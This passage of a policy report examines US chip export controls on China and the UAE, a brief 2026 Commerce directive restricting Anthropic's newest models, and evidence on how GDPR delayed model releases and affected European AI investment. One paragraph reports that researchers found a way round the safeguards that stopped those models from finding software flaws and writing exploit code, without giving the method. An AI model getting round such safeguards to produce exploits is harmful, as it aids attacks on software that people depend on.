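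The next dispute was about a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million would more than double the stock China had at the end of 2025. Actual volumes have been far lower. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, mentions 250,000 H200s made for China and reports that Nvidia then moved H200 production capacity to newer chips for American customers.

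In a May report, CNAS (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on AI computing power, since new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Exported chips therefore can't be replaced as quickly as exports in most industries. The Institute for Progress concludes that the United States loses more computing power than China gains from every H200 exported to China, because the same production lines could have made a more powerful chip for an American data centre. This is true only while supply is fixed. If Chinese orders led manufacturers to build more factories, some of the loss would eventually disappear.

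Buyers in other countries need a licence from Washington, and because chips are scarce, they also have to compete for them with Google and Microsoft.

### The United Arab Emirates

Few governments are better able to pay for computing power than that of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). CNAS finds that the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed public money worldwide for sovereign AI, government-backed projects to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The total combines announced funding with money already spent, so it reflects ambition more than capacity.

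Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, which has a budget of $3.54 billion, is already operating. It has more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, equivalent to perhaps 10,000 H100s. That is about an eighth of Horinger's computing power and less than 1% of Colossus 2's. At around $40,000 each, the chips would account for only about $160 million of the budget, so the rest must pay for other things or later expansion.

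The American company Oracle runs the cloud on infrastructure from the Emirati group G42. Keeping government data inside the emirate does increase control over it, but the chips are still American. Since October 2023, Nvidia has needed a US licence to sell its best ones to the UAE. As CNAS puts it, building national data centres "only shifts exposure" from one layer of American technology to another.

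American officials also have strategic reasons to care who hosts large data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a short time to pull ahead. On that view, a large data centre in a Gulf monarchy is a risk even if its owner can pay for it and an American company runs it.

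The UAE can't buy more Nvidia chips than Washington allows, however much money it has and however it changes its own technology laws. No one knows whether money and light regulation would be enough with an unlimited licence, since the UAE has never had one.

### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't import an Nvidia chip could usually rent one in another country. In its April 2026 report on smuggling, Epoch AI described such rentals as generally permitted under American rules, subject to checks on the customer and the intended use.

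Nvidia acted first to limit such rentals. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in early November that the company's partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. Meanwhile, the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million.

The government followed on 19 November with a rule that took effect immediately. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule restricts the data centre's chip supply, so a Malaysian operator with a large Chinese tenant may be unable to get new hardware for any of its customers.

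The American rule was aimed at China, but it quickly reduced what companies in other countries could build or finance. Citing press reports, Nanos and colleagues write that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had reportedly suspended loans for related projects.

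The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses foreign chips entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). The rule may not cut off access completely, and Moonshot may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage.

If the forecast is right, users would notice a difference even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release as the last. A developer's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every twelve. If other developers were in the same position, the slower schedule alone would add about three months to the average Chinese lag. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may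 fall behind by up to nine months. If that means the total lag, it is only slightly worse than the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured between 2023 and early 2026.

The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on models, and it may change. Rhodium Group, a research firm, wrote in *Recursive Self-Denial* on 2 December that Washington could bargain over its controls with China or enforce them strictly, but that something in between was more likely.

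### The order that took two models offline

Chip licences determine who can get the hardware. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same body of law to control access to finished models.

On 12 June the department sent Anthropic a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The government didn't publish it, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes its terms. Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, or to give any foreign person access to them. This requirement applied worldwide, including to foreigners who worked for Anthropic in the United States.

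Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, though the letter didn't order it to withdraw the models from American users. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced AI models.

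The government was worried about hacking. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that stopped people from using the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. It also said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. The public can't easily judge who was right, because neither the letter nor the evidence was published at the time.

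Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then offer that model to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption didn't cover Fable 5, which Anthropic had released widely.

The department ended the directive altogether on 30 June, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* attributes the decision to Anthropic's work with the government, but says it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

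The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Lawyers found the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in every country. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* contrasts it with the administration's decision a year earlier to drop a Biden-era rule on AI exports because it would have stifled innovation.

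The directive's legal basis was also uncertain. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had it. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The directive ended so soon that it settled little about how far the department's powers extend.

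Anthropic had already built both models, so the directive mainly delayed their use. But it also covered Anthropic's foreign researchers and engineers, and for two weeks the company needed a licence to let them work with its best models. If the restriction had lasted for months, it could have slowed the development of its next models.

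## How EU data protection law delayed the release of models

The US government's directive kept Fable 5 from European users for 18 days, but Europe's own privacy rules have delayed some American models for much longer. The main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, before anyone was training chatbots on a large part of the public internet.

### What the GDPR asks of a developer

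The GDPR covers the processing of personal data, meaning almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person. This includes collecting web pages that mention people and training a model on those pages.

Article 3 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), covers companies that serve people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It also covers any company with an establishment in the EU that processes personal data in the context of that establishment's activities. Meta runs its European business from Ireland, so the GDPR still applies if it trains on a French user's posts in an American data centre. A laboratory that copies French web pages but has no office or customers in Europe is a harder case, because a regulator would have to show that the copying amounts to monitoring.

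The company also needs a legal ground for using the data. The GDPR offers six. Consent is the best known, but developers can't ask everyone mentioned on the web, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests", which doesn't require permission. To use this ground, a company must pass a three-step test: it must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

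People can still object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. The timing of an objection matters a lot for AI because a developer can easily remove one person's posts from a dataset before training, but removing their influence from a finished model is much harder.

Fines for breaking these basic rules can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Meta's revenue was about $135 billion in 2023, so its maximum fine would have been over $5 billion.

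### Meta's plan and the pause

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it wanted to train its large language model on public content posted by adults in Europe on Facebook and Instagram. Meta relied on legitimate interests, a legal basis under EU data protection law that does not require consent. In May it sent more than two billion notifications telling users that it would use their posts unless they filled in an objection form, according to the think tank CEPA. Its new privacy policy was due to take effect on 26 June.

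SpaceDaily reported that the campaign group Noyb filed complaints in 11 European countries. Noyb said Meta planned to use all the data it had collected since 2007, including non-public data. That is much broader than the plan the DPC describes.

Meta's main defence was that it was doing openly what its competitors had already done. Fratta (2024), writing for Meta in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, said that Google and OpenAI had already used Europeans' data to train AI. If so, regulators stopped Meta after it announced its plan in advance, while its competitors had finished training before anyone could object. The complaint about uneven enforcement is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Meta's plan was lawful.

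Meta met the DPC on 13 June and then postponed the training indefinitely, according to *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024), a press release from Hamburg's data protection authority. The DPC (2024) welcomed the decision the next day, saying it had "identified a number of issues" and passed on its concerns. CEPA goes further and writes that the DPC had said the plan violated the GDPR. Meta paused at the regulator's request, without a formal finding against it or a fine.

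The pause also led Meta to delay the European launch of its chatbot, Meta AI. The company said that without local information it could offer only "a second-rate experience" (Baker, 2024, *Meta Delays Launching AI Models in Europe Amid Regulator Concern*).

Meta then went further than the DPC had asked and decided not to release its new multimodal Llama model in Europe. A multimodal model can handle images, audio or video as well as text. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", but no regulator had told it to withhold the model. The DPC's request concerned training on European posts, and Llama was a finished model that Meta was about to release elsewhere. CEPA adds that Meta sold its Ray-Ban smart glasses in Europe without their AI features.

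### What the authorities said in December 2024

National authorities had no common position on how the GDPR applies to AI models. In September 2024 the DPC asked for one from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which these authorities sit. The EDPB answered three months later in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

One of the DPC's questions was whether a trained model itself contains personal data. A model stores parameters instead of records, but people can sometimes extract parts of the training data from it. The EDPB answered that authorities have to decide case by case. They should treat a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data used in training, either by examining the model directly or by querying it, is insignificant.

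An authority may also reach different conclusions about a model that is open to the public and one that only employees can use. This probably makes anonymity harder to establish for an open-weight model such as Llama, because anyone can download it and try to extract personal data from it by any method, including methods invented after its release.

The opinion was fairly good news for developers on the legal ground, because the EDPB accepted that building a chatbot can be a legitimate interest. But a developer that could achieve its purpose just as effectively without personal data fails the second step, which requires that using the data be necessary.

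The third step, weighing the company's interest against people's rights, depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who posts publicly on Facebook might expect strangers to read the post but not expect a company to train a model on it. The EDPB added that mentioning AI training in a privacy policy isn't enough to create that expectation.

If the balance seems to go against the company, it can add safeguards. For example, it could replace real names with invented ones or skip websites whose owners ask not to be copied. It could also wait between collecting data and using it, so that people have time to object, or let anyone opt out for any reason.

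If a developer trains a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority can fine the developer or order it to erase that data. If that isn't possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided that this is proportionate. A business that uses someone else's model also has to make appropriate checks that the developer trained it lawfully. But if the model is truly anonymous, unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful to use the model afterwards.

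An order to delete a frontier model seems unlikely, but it could destroy a very large investment, so even a small risk might make a company cautious.

The opinion left some uncertainty. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* that the opinion didn't cover special category data, which includes information about health, religion and political opinions. The GDPR protects this data more strictly than other personal data, and both the web and Facebook are full of it.

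### Training resumes, with conditions

Meta revised its plan after the opinion and gave the DPC new documents. The regulator consulted the other European authorities and made recommendations, mostly about giving people more information and making it easier to object. According to the DPC (2025), Meta gave users longer notice and a simpler objection form, which worked inside its apps and had been available for over a year. Meta also updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering the datasets and the model's output. The plan excluded private posts, and users could keep all their old public posts out of training by making them private.

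The new start date was 27 May 2025, eleven months after the original. The DPC also required a report, due that October, on how well the safeguards were working.

The DPC didn't formally approve the plan, but the legal commentary *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data* interprets the DPC's statement as implying that it had no objection, including to Meta's use of legitimate interests. Hamburg's authority sent Meta a hearing letter after the statement came out, so a company could satisfy its lead regulator and still face questions from another.

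LinkedIn's later case looks more orderly. The DPC (2025) says that LinkedIn gave notice in March 2025 of training planned for early November. The regulator identified risks and made recommendations, as it had with Meta, but LinkedIn had allowed more than seven months for the review, compared with about three in Meta's original timetable.

EU data protection law delayed Meta's use of only one source of training data, European posts. Meta kept building models with other data and released the Llama 4 series in April 2025, before it was due to start training on those posts. Llama 4 came out everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

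Meta AI had also reached the EU by then, 18 months after its American launch. So Meta launched the chatbot without European data, though it had said the product would be second-rate without it. Perhaps the data mattered less than Meta had claimed, or the company decided that a worse chatbot was better than none. Either way, the missing data can't fully explain the delay.

European posts might still help a model handle slang, smaller languages and local references, but they would probably help much less with coding or scientific reasoning, which count for more in comparisons of frontier models.

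### How common the delays are

Meta is an unusual case because it owns a huge store of personal posts. The GovAI study provides broader evidence, covering 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. When a model reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or not at all, its researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, or about 41 and 26 releases. Together these nearly match the 68 cases that GovAI reports, so its total seems to count a model twice if it was held back in both places.

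GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, though not necessarily to regulation alone. Nine others seem to have had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. If regulation accounted for the same share of cases in the EU as in the whole sample, it was the main reason that about one in eleven EU releases was delayed or withheld.

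Data protection law was the main regulatory cause of the delays, especially where companies wanted to train on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models, and Meta's decision on multimodal Llama fits that pattern. This may be partly because a photograph or voice recording can identify a person even without a name.

Meta held back about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. All four were subject to the same law, so differences between the companies must also matter. Meta had users' posts to train on, and the Irish regulator had already fined it over data transfers. It also gives Llama away, so withholding it from Europe loses fewer sales than withholding a paid chatbot would.

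The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, but they warned that enforcement could still create obstacles later (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*). The study, which ended in May, could hardly have found much of an effect, because the Act's provisions on general-purpose models applied for only its last ten months and regulators couldn't enforce them until August 2026.

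### How long Europeans waited

The 11% figure counts a week's delay the same as a permanent refusal, so it doesn't measure how much Europeans missed. Access to the best model is a more useful test. GovAI checked when people could get whichever model ranked highest on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index at the time. The UK never had to wait, and the EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the top model and its web app wasn't available there.

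Even then, European software developers could use Claude 3 Opus from the first day through its API, the interface for building other products. A start-up in Berlin could have sold an application based on the world's best model while its own staff could not use the chatbot. This is evidence that late releases have not seriously handicapped European companies that build on frontier models, though it is only one case. A company that needed a multimodal Llama model had stronger grounds for complaint.

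Some products took much longer. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, reached the EU nine months after the United States, and at first only eight member states, according to TechRepublic. Google had also postponed its Bard chatbot after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns. Vera Jourová, the EU commissioner who led work on the GDPR, told CEPA that Europeans might get new technology "one, two months, half a year later" and seemed to consider this delay acceptable for making sure it was safe. Meta AI's 18-month delay was three times her upper figure, although Europeans could use ChatGPT in the meantime.

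Delays have become less common. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK. Companies limited a few models, including Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, to selected organisations. GovAI's researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation, and the June directive supports this view.

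The study offers two explanations for the decline. AI companies have become more commercial, with larger compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and regulators have clarified how the GDPR applies to language models. The Meta case fits the second explanation, but both changes happened over the same years and the study doesn't separate their effects.

### Whether to believe the companies

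Outsiders seldom know why a company held back a product, and much of the public evidence comes from the company itself. Blaming regulation is more attractive than admitting a product isn't ready, and it may help get the regulation changed. CEPA reports that many European policymakers think companies are slowing releases on purpose to make a political point. GovAI's count of 56 regulatory cases could therefore be too high.

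The companies' explanation that data protection law delayed their releases is probably at least partly right. Statements by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) confirm that it raised concerns before Meta stopped its training. A company that sells subscriptions would also lose paying customers if it delayed a release in a large, rich market for purely political reasons.

Press coverage has sometimes claimed more than the study found. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute writes that EU data protection rules are "stalling AI adoption". But GovAI measured when models became available, not how many people use AI, and according to the *AI Competitiveness Tracker*, Europeans use it about as much as Americans do. John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, told Markeviciute that European regulation, primarily the GDPR, had led companies "to sometimes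 delay model releases". His statement is closer to the findings, though it is firmer than the study's summary, which includes the word "tentatively".

### Apple's Siri and a different law

The dispute over companies' motives resumed in June 2026, when Apple said it would delay its new Siri AI in the EU. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires it to give competing services access to the iPhone functions its own services use. A rival AI assistant should therefore be able to work with the phone much as Siri does.

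The European Commission replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA prevents the company from launching new products. Its spokesperson, whom Markeviciute quotes in *The EU's Digital Markets Act*, said Apple had failed to find a way to open the iPhone that met EU privacy and security standards, and had then asked for an exemption. The Commission refused, arguing that an exemption would have denied other AI assistants an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users.

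The two accounts are compatible. The DMA allowed Apple to launch Siri AI on a condition that Apple preferred not to accept. Apple would probably have released the product in the EU without the DMA, so the law was a cause of the delay even though it didn't forbid the launch. Neither side's public statements establish whether Apple could have complied in time, which is a technical question.

A Commission spokesperson compared the DMA to a speed limit. Markeviciute objects that a speed limit is fixed, whereas the Commission keeps reassessing what platforms have to do. She also found little economic evidence of benefits in the Commission's three-year review of the law. Web browsers were one exception. After the DMA gave smaller browsers a better chance on phones, Aloha reported a 250% increase in new users, and Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. If AI assistants followed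 the same pattern, the DMA could help smaller developers, including European ones, find customers.

Apple had already delayed its earlier AI features, Apple Intelligence, for the same stated reason, and released them in the EU in spring 2025. The DMA case also has less to do with building models than Meta's case does. Siri AI runs on Google's technology, and Europeans can use Google's Gemini models in other apps, so they lack only an assistant built into the phone. GovAI's finding that data protection was the main obstacle applies only to the four companies it studied, which didn't include Apple.

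### The proposed changes to the GDPR

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to make it easier for AI developers to follow, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2025) marks the changes in the text of the law. A new article would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent.

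The proposal would change less than it seems to, because the EDPB already accepts legitimate interests in principle and a company would still have to weigh its interests against people's rights, which is the hardest part of the test. The proposal is stricter than current law in one respect. People would have an unconditional right to object, whereas they now need grounds relating to their particular situation. The EDPB had listed such an opt-out as a voluntary safeguard.

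A second amendment covers the sensitive data that the EDPB's opinion left out. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting it and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could keep the data but would have to prevent it from appearing in the model's output. This amendment could matter more in practice than the first, because no one can check every sentence in a dataset of that size for hints about somebody's health or religion.

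In the summer of 2026, the European Parliament was still considering the package, which is separate from the AI Act amendments that the EU adopted in July. Markeviciute notes that the EU was also reviewing its copyright rules, and that stricter ones could make advanced models harder to get in Europe even if the GDPR became easier to follow. The delays to public releases that GovAI had counted since 2018 had already stopped in early 2026, while the GDPR was still unamended.

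## Whether data protection law moved AI investment and research out of Europe

Some critics of the GDPR think it did more harm by driving away money and researchers while the AI industry was still forming than by delaying products such as chatbots. Delayed products eventually arrive, but a start-up that couldn't find an investor in 2018 may never exist. Economists have tested parts of the critics' claim, mostly by comparing Europe with the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018.

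### How the comparison works

Nearly all of these studies use difference-in-differences. Suppose that before a privacy law, investors make 100 deals a month with European start-ups and 200 with American ones. A year later, they make 105 a month in Europe and 240 in the United States. Assuming that European deals would also have grown by 20% without the law, there would have been 120 a month. The estimated effect is a loss of 15 deals a month, or 12.5%, even though European deals increased.

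Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before the law, but not whether Europe would have kept pace afterwards without it. If there was an American boom in the same year, they could not tell its effect apart from damage caused by the law.

The method also exaggerates Europe's loss if the law shifts deals to the United States. If ten deals move, for example, Europe drops from 100 to 90 and the United States rises from 200 to 210. Europe has lost 10% of its deals, but the method gives 14%, because it assumes that without the law Europe would have grown 5%, as the United States did.

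### American investors after May 2018

Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, applied this method to 97,717 funding deals from 2014 to 2019. Their European group has 24 countries, including the UK, which was still bound by the GDPR at the time. After May 2018, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to American deals led by European investors. This comparison is slightly odd because it uses European investors in America to predict what American investors in Europe would have done. But the fall was almost as large, about 19%, when the researchers compared European and American deals that had only American investors.

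European investors also made fewer deals at home, but the drop was smaller and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. The researchers think the law made start-ups harder to assess, especially from another continent. American investors joined deals led by a European investor more often, which fits that explanation.

American-led deals fell by about 25% for start-ups that depend on data and 15% for the rest. The researchers identified the first group by keywords such as "AI", "apps", "social media" and "e-commerce", so it mixes AI companies with online shops. The drop in American investors' deals also shrank, from as much as 26% in the first ten months to about 15% at the end of 2019.

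Jia and colleagues put the lost American investment at $1.58 billion a year, but this figure is much less certain than the fall in the number of deals. It rests on an estimated 10% drop in the amount invested, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 19%, so the loss could be anywhere from zero to about $3 billion a year. The underlying table also seems to contain an error, because it shows deals led by Americans bringing in more money per month than deals with any American investor, which is impossible if the second group includes the first.

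Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) have since revised the paper under the same title. They added a comparison between industries that rely heavily on data and industries that don't, which cancels out anything that hurt all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy. Deals with American investors but no European ones still fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy industries, relative to the others.

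But an American boom in data-heavy industries wouldn't cancel out, and there was one in AI. Martin and von Grafenstein's 2026 review of the evidence, *Innovation and the GDPR*, reports that American AI investment more than doubled from 2018 to 2020, while European AI investment stagnated or fell.

### Where the 26% figure comes from

People often say that the GDPR cut European venture investment by 26%. The American think tank ITIF, for example, writes that venture capital investment in European technology firms has fallen by that much relative to the United States since the law. ITIF cites a 2025 essay, *The Constitution of Innovation* by Garicano, Holmström and Petit, but the number predates the essay.

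*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* by Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), published in its final form in *Marketing Science* in 2021, found 26.1% fewer monthly deals in the EU than expected from the American trend. The journal's publisher summarised the results in INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The figure covers technology start-ups of all kinds during the law's first eleven months, as the data ended in April 2019. It doesn't measure the amount of money invested or show what has happened since.

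The difference between deals and money matters because the estimates for money have changed so much. In November 2018, ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* used the first version of the study to report a drop of more than 50% in money invested. There were 18% fewer deals and they were about 40% smaller, which leaves 0.82 × 0.60, or 49%, of the original amount. By June 2025, the estimated fall in money was 13% for deals led by Americans. The main estimates of the fall in the number of deals have stayed between 18% and 26% across versions, although they don't all cover the same investors.

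An American boom alone probably can't explain the fall in deals. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, report a similarly large effect when comparing the EU with the rest of the world, mainly countries such as Canada, Israel, India and Japan. They also warn that their results are difficult to generalise to other places and privacy laws.

Even so, total venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, according to Martin and von Grafenstein. The "fall" in the amount invested was therefore a slowdown in growth, as in the example of the 105 deals.

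Silicon Continent correctly quotes the 26% as a fall in venture capital deals. It also quotes a separate 26% figure for the amount of data that European companies store.

### Storing and processing data

That second figure comes from Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024). *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* uses a global cloud-computing provider's records on tens of thousands of companies from 2015 to 2021. It compares companies that operated only in the EU with similar American companies in the same industry. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computation, relative to the American ones.

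The researchers then used a model to estimate how much the law had raised the cost of data, including security, record-keeping and the risk of fines. In the model, a company needs both data and computation and can't easily replace one with the other, so if companies still cut back on data more than on computation, data must have become much more expensive. Demirer and colleagues put the increase at 22% in their February 2026 revision, compared with 20% in an earlier version.

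Data is a small part of most companies' costs, though, so total production costs rose by only about 0.6% for software companies and 0.1% for manufacturers.

Martin and von Grafenstein don't accept the study as evidence that the GDPR slowed the use of data. They point out that the law regulates the processing of personal data, which includes computation, so there is no clear reason for it to make storage more expensive relative to computing. The largest drop was among manufacturers, who presumably handle less personal data than software companies. They also suspect that the American AI boom explains much of the gap, since AI needs a lot of cloud computing. European demand for cloud services quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, but American demand grew faster.

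These objections are good, especially those to the 22% figure. The gap in cloud use may be real, but the study can't separate the law's effect from the boom's.

Even if the 22% is right, it matters little for the cost of a frontier model. Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion words and word fragments, at about four bytes each. The text would take up 60 terabytes and cost $1,200 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Doubling that would make almost no difference to a developer that spends billions on computation. Whether the developer could lawfully use the text at all would matter much more, and cloud bills are a poor measure of that.

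### AI patents

Patents are a more direct measure of research. Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, counted AI patents by country and found that countries under the GDPR had lower rates of AI patenting after its announcement than countries outside it. They argue that inventors expected trouble getting personal data and changed their plans early. Jia and colleagues found no significant effect on venture investment in 2016, when the EU adopted the law, so investors seem to have reacted more slowly.

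Yoon and colleagues also found a larger effect in countries whose culture is less comfortable with uncertainty. Their cultural scores come partly from surveys of IBM employees around 1970, so this result calls for some caution. A more basic problem is that their definition of AI includes hardware and planning software, which may need no personal data, so national totals can't show whether the missing patents were for technologies the law made harder to develop.

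In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) dealt with this by sorting AI patents by how much data the technology needs. They classified deep learning, the family of methods behind today's large models, as data-intensive. They classified systems based on hand-written rules as data-saving, along with methods that reuse an existing model or train on artificial data. They followed patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021, and compared applicants that depended heavily on European markets with those that didn't.

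Patent applicants more exposed to the law moved towards data-saving methods, as one would expect if the law made data harder to use, but the shift was small. Martin and von Grafenstein report 1.6% more data-saving patents and 1.5% fewer data-intensive ones, with a 1.1% fall in EU companies' total AI patenting after 2018.

Most of the change came from companies based in the EU, although the GDPR also covers American companies that serve Europeans. This supports Arthur Mensch's complaint that European rules burden European developers more. Frey and colleagues also found that the law strengthened the position of established companies, which may already have the data that newcomers must collect.

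### The estimate that regulation explains 2% of the gap

The strongest case on the other side is *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics (LSE) discussion paper by Tomić and Dragičević (2026). It attributes only 1.7% of the gap in research intensity between the EU and the United States to strict regulation. Research intensity is spending on research and development as a share of GDP.

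The study used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how research intensity varies with six factors. It then multiplied each factor's estimated effect by the difference in that factor between the EU and the United States, and expressed the result as a share of the gap in research intensity.

| Factor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Mix of industries | 48% |
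| Public research spending | 34% |
| Depth of venture capital | 12% |
| Market size and integration | 8% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% |

The confidence interval for regulation's share runs from −4.0% to 9.7%, so on these figures regulation is at most a minor cause. But the factors' shares add up to about 155%. Tomić and Dragičević explain that the factors overlap, which means the method doesn't separate their effects cleanly.

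Their measure of regulation is a bigger problem. They use an index of product market regulation from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It covers things like barriers to entry and state control of business, but doesn't measure privacy law. A country could adopt the GDPR without much change in its score. The 1.7% is therefore evidence about European regulation in a broad, older sense, but hardly any about the GDPR.

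Some of the other factors may also be partly results of regulation. If privacy law discouraged digital companies, Europe would have fewer of them, and the method would count the effect as part of Europe's mix of industries. But the GDPR can't explain the whole gap, which was already 0.82 percentage points in 2005, well before the law took effect in 2018. The gap had reached 1.40 points by 2023, but Tomić and Dragičević found no acceleration when the GDPR took effect. This timing is better evidence for their case than the 1.7%.

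Their patent results are harder to interpret. To study the GDPR, they counted patents in computer security and cryptography, which grew by 23% in the EU and 47% in the United States. Patents with an international team of applicants or inventors, which they treat as higher quality, grew by 71% in the EU and 44% in the United States. But the GDPR creates demand for security technology, so these results provide little evidence about whether the law discouraged AI research.

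AI patent applications from the EU were 98% higher in 2021 than their average for 2016 to 2020, while those from the United States were 79% higher, according to Tomić and Dragičević. The GDPR was already in force for about half of the earlier period, so this isn't a before-and-after test. The applications were also all to the European Patent Office, where European companies are probably more likely to file than American ones. Even so, the result is some evidence against the view that the GDPR crippled European AI research.

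### Whether researchers left

Tomić and Dragičević also looked for a brain drain by comparing where the inventors of AI patents lived with where the applicants were based. Each year from 2018 to 2022, European applicants had 22 to 47 more patents with American inventors than American applicants had with European inventors. They conclude that AI talent flows from the United States to the EU.

The data don't really show whether researchers moved from one country to another. An inventor who lives in California and works for a German company counts as part of the cross-border flow, although nobody has moved to Germany. The flow could just as well mean that European companies put their laboratories in America. A French researcher who emigrates to California becomes an American inventor in the data, so the method can't detect the brain drain it was meant to test.

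The American share of European companies' inventors fell from 11.8% in 2018 to 8.1% in 2022. It should have risen if the GDPR had pushed those companies to do their AI research in America. Over the same years, the number of AI patents that American companies filed with European inventors more than doubled, from about 34 to 77. Neither trend looks like research leaving Europe, though the numbers are small and don't count people who emigrated.

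### What the review of the evidence concluded

Martin and von Grafenstein planned to call their review "Much Ado about Little?" because they expected modest effects at most. They instead concluded that the GDPR has a significant negative effect on innovation in Europe.

They reached that conclusion despite rejecting some well-known studies. One of these found that a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared around 2018 and that the number of new apps fell by half. Critics have pointed out that Google was removing low-quality apps at the time, and that Apple's store had no similar drop. Another study claimed that clinical trials had moved out of Europe because of the GDPR, but it didn't account for Covid.

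Much of the evidence comes from surveys of German companies. In 2024, 52% of the companies surveyed by the digital industry association Bitkom said that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% a year or two earlier. The research institute ZEW put the share at 24% among companies in the information economy, up from 13% in 2020. Both surveys cover years after ChatGPT's release and suggest that the problem is growing.

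But the survey answers are also opinions about why using AI is difficult, from companies that would mostly like fewer rules. A company that has just begun to use AI is more likely to run into privacy law than one that hasn't tried, so complaints could rise because more companies use AI. The questions were also about using AI, not investing in it or researching it, and Europe uses AI about as much as the United States does.

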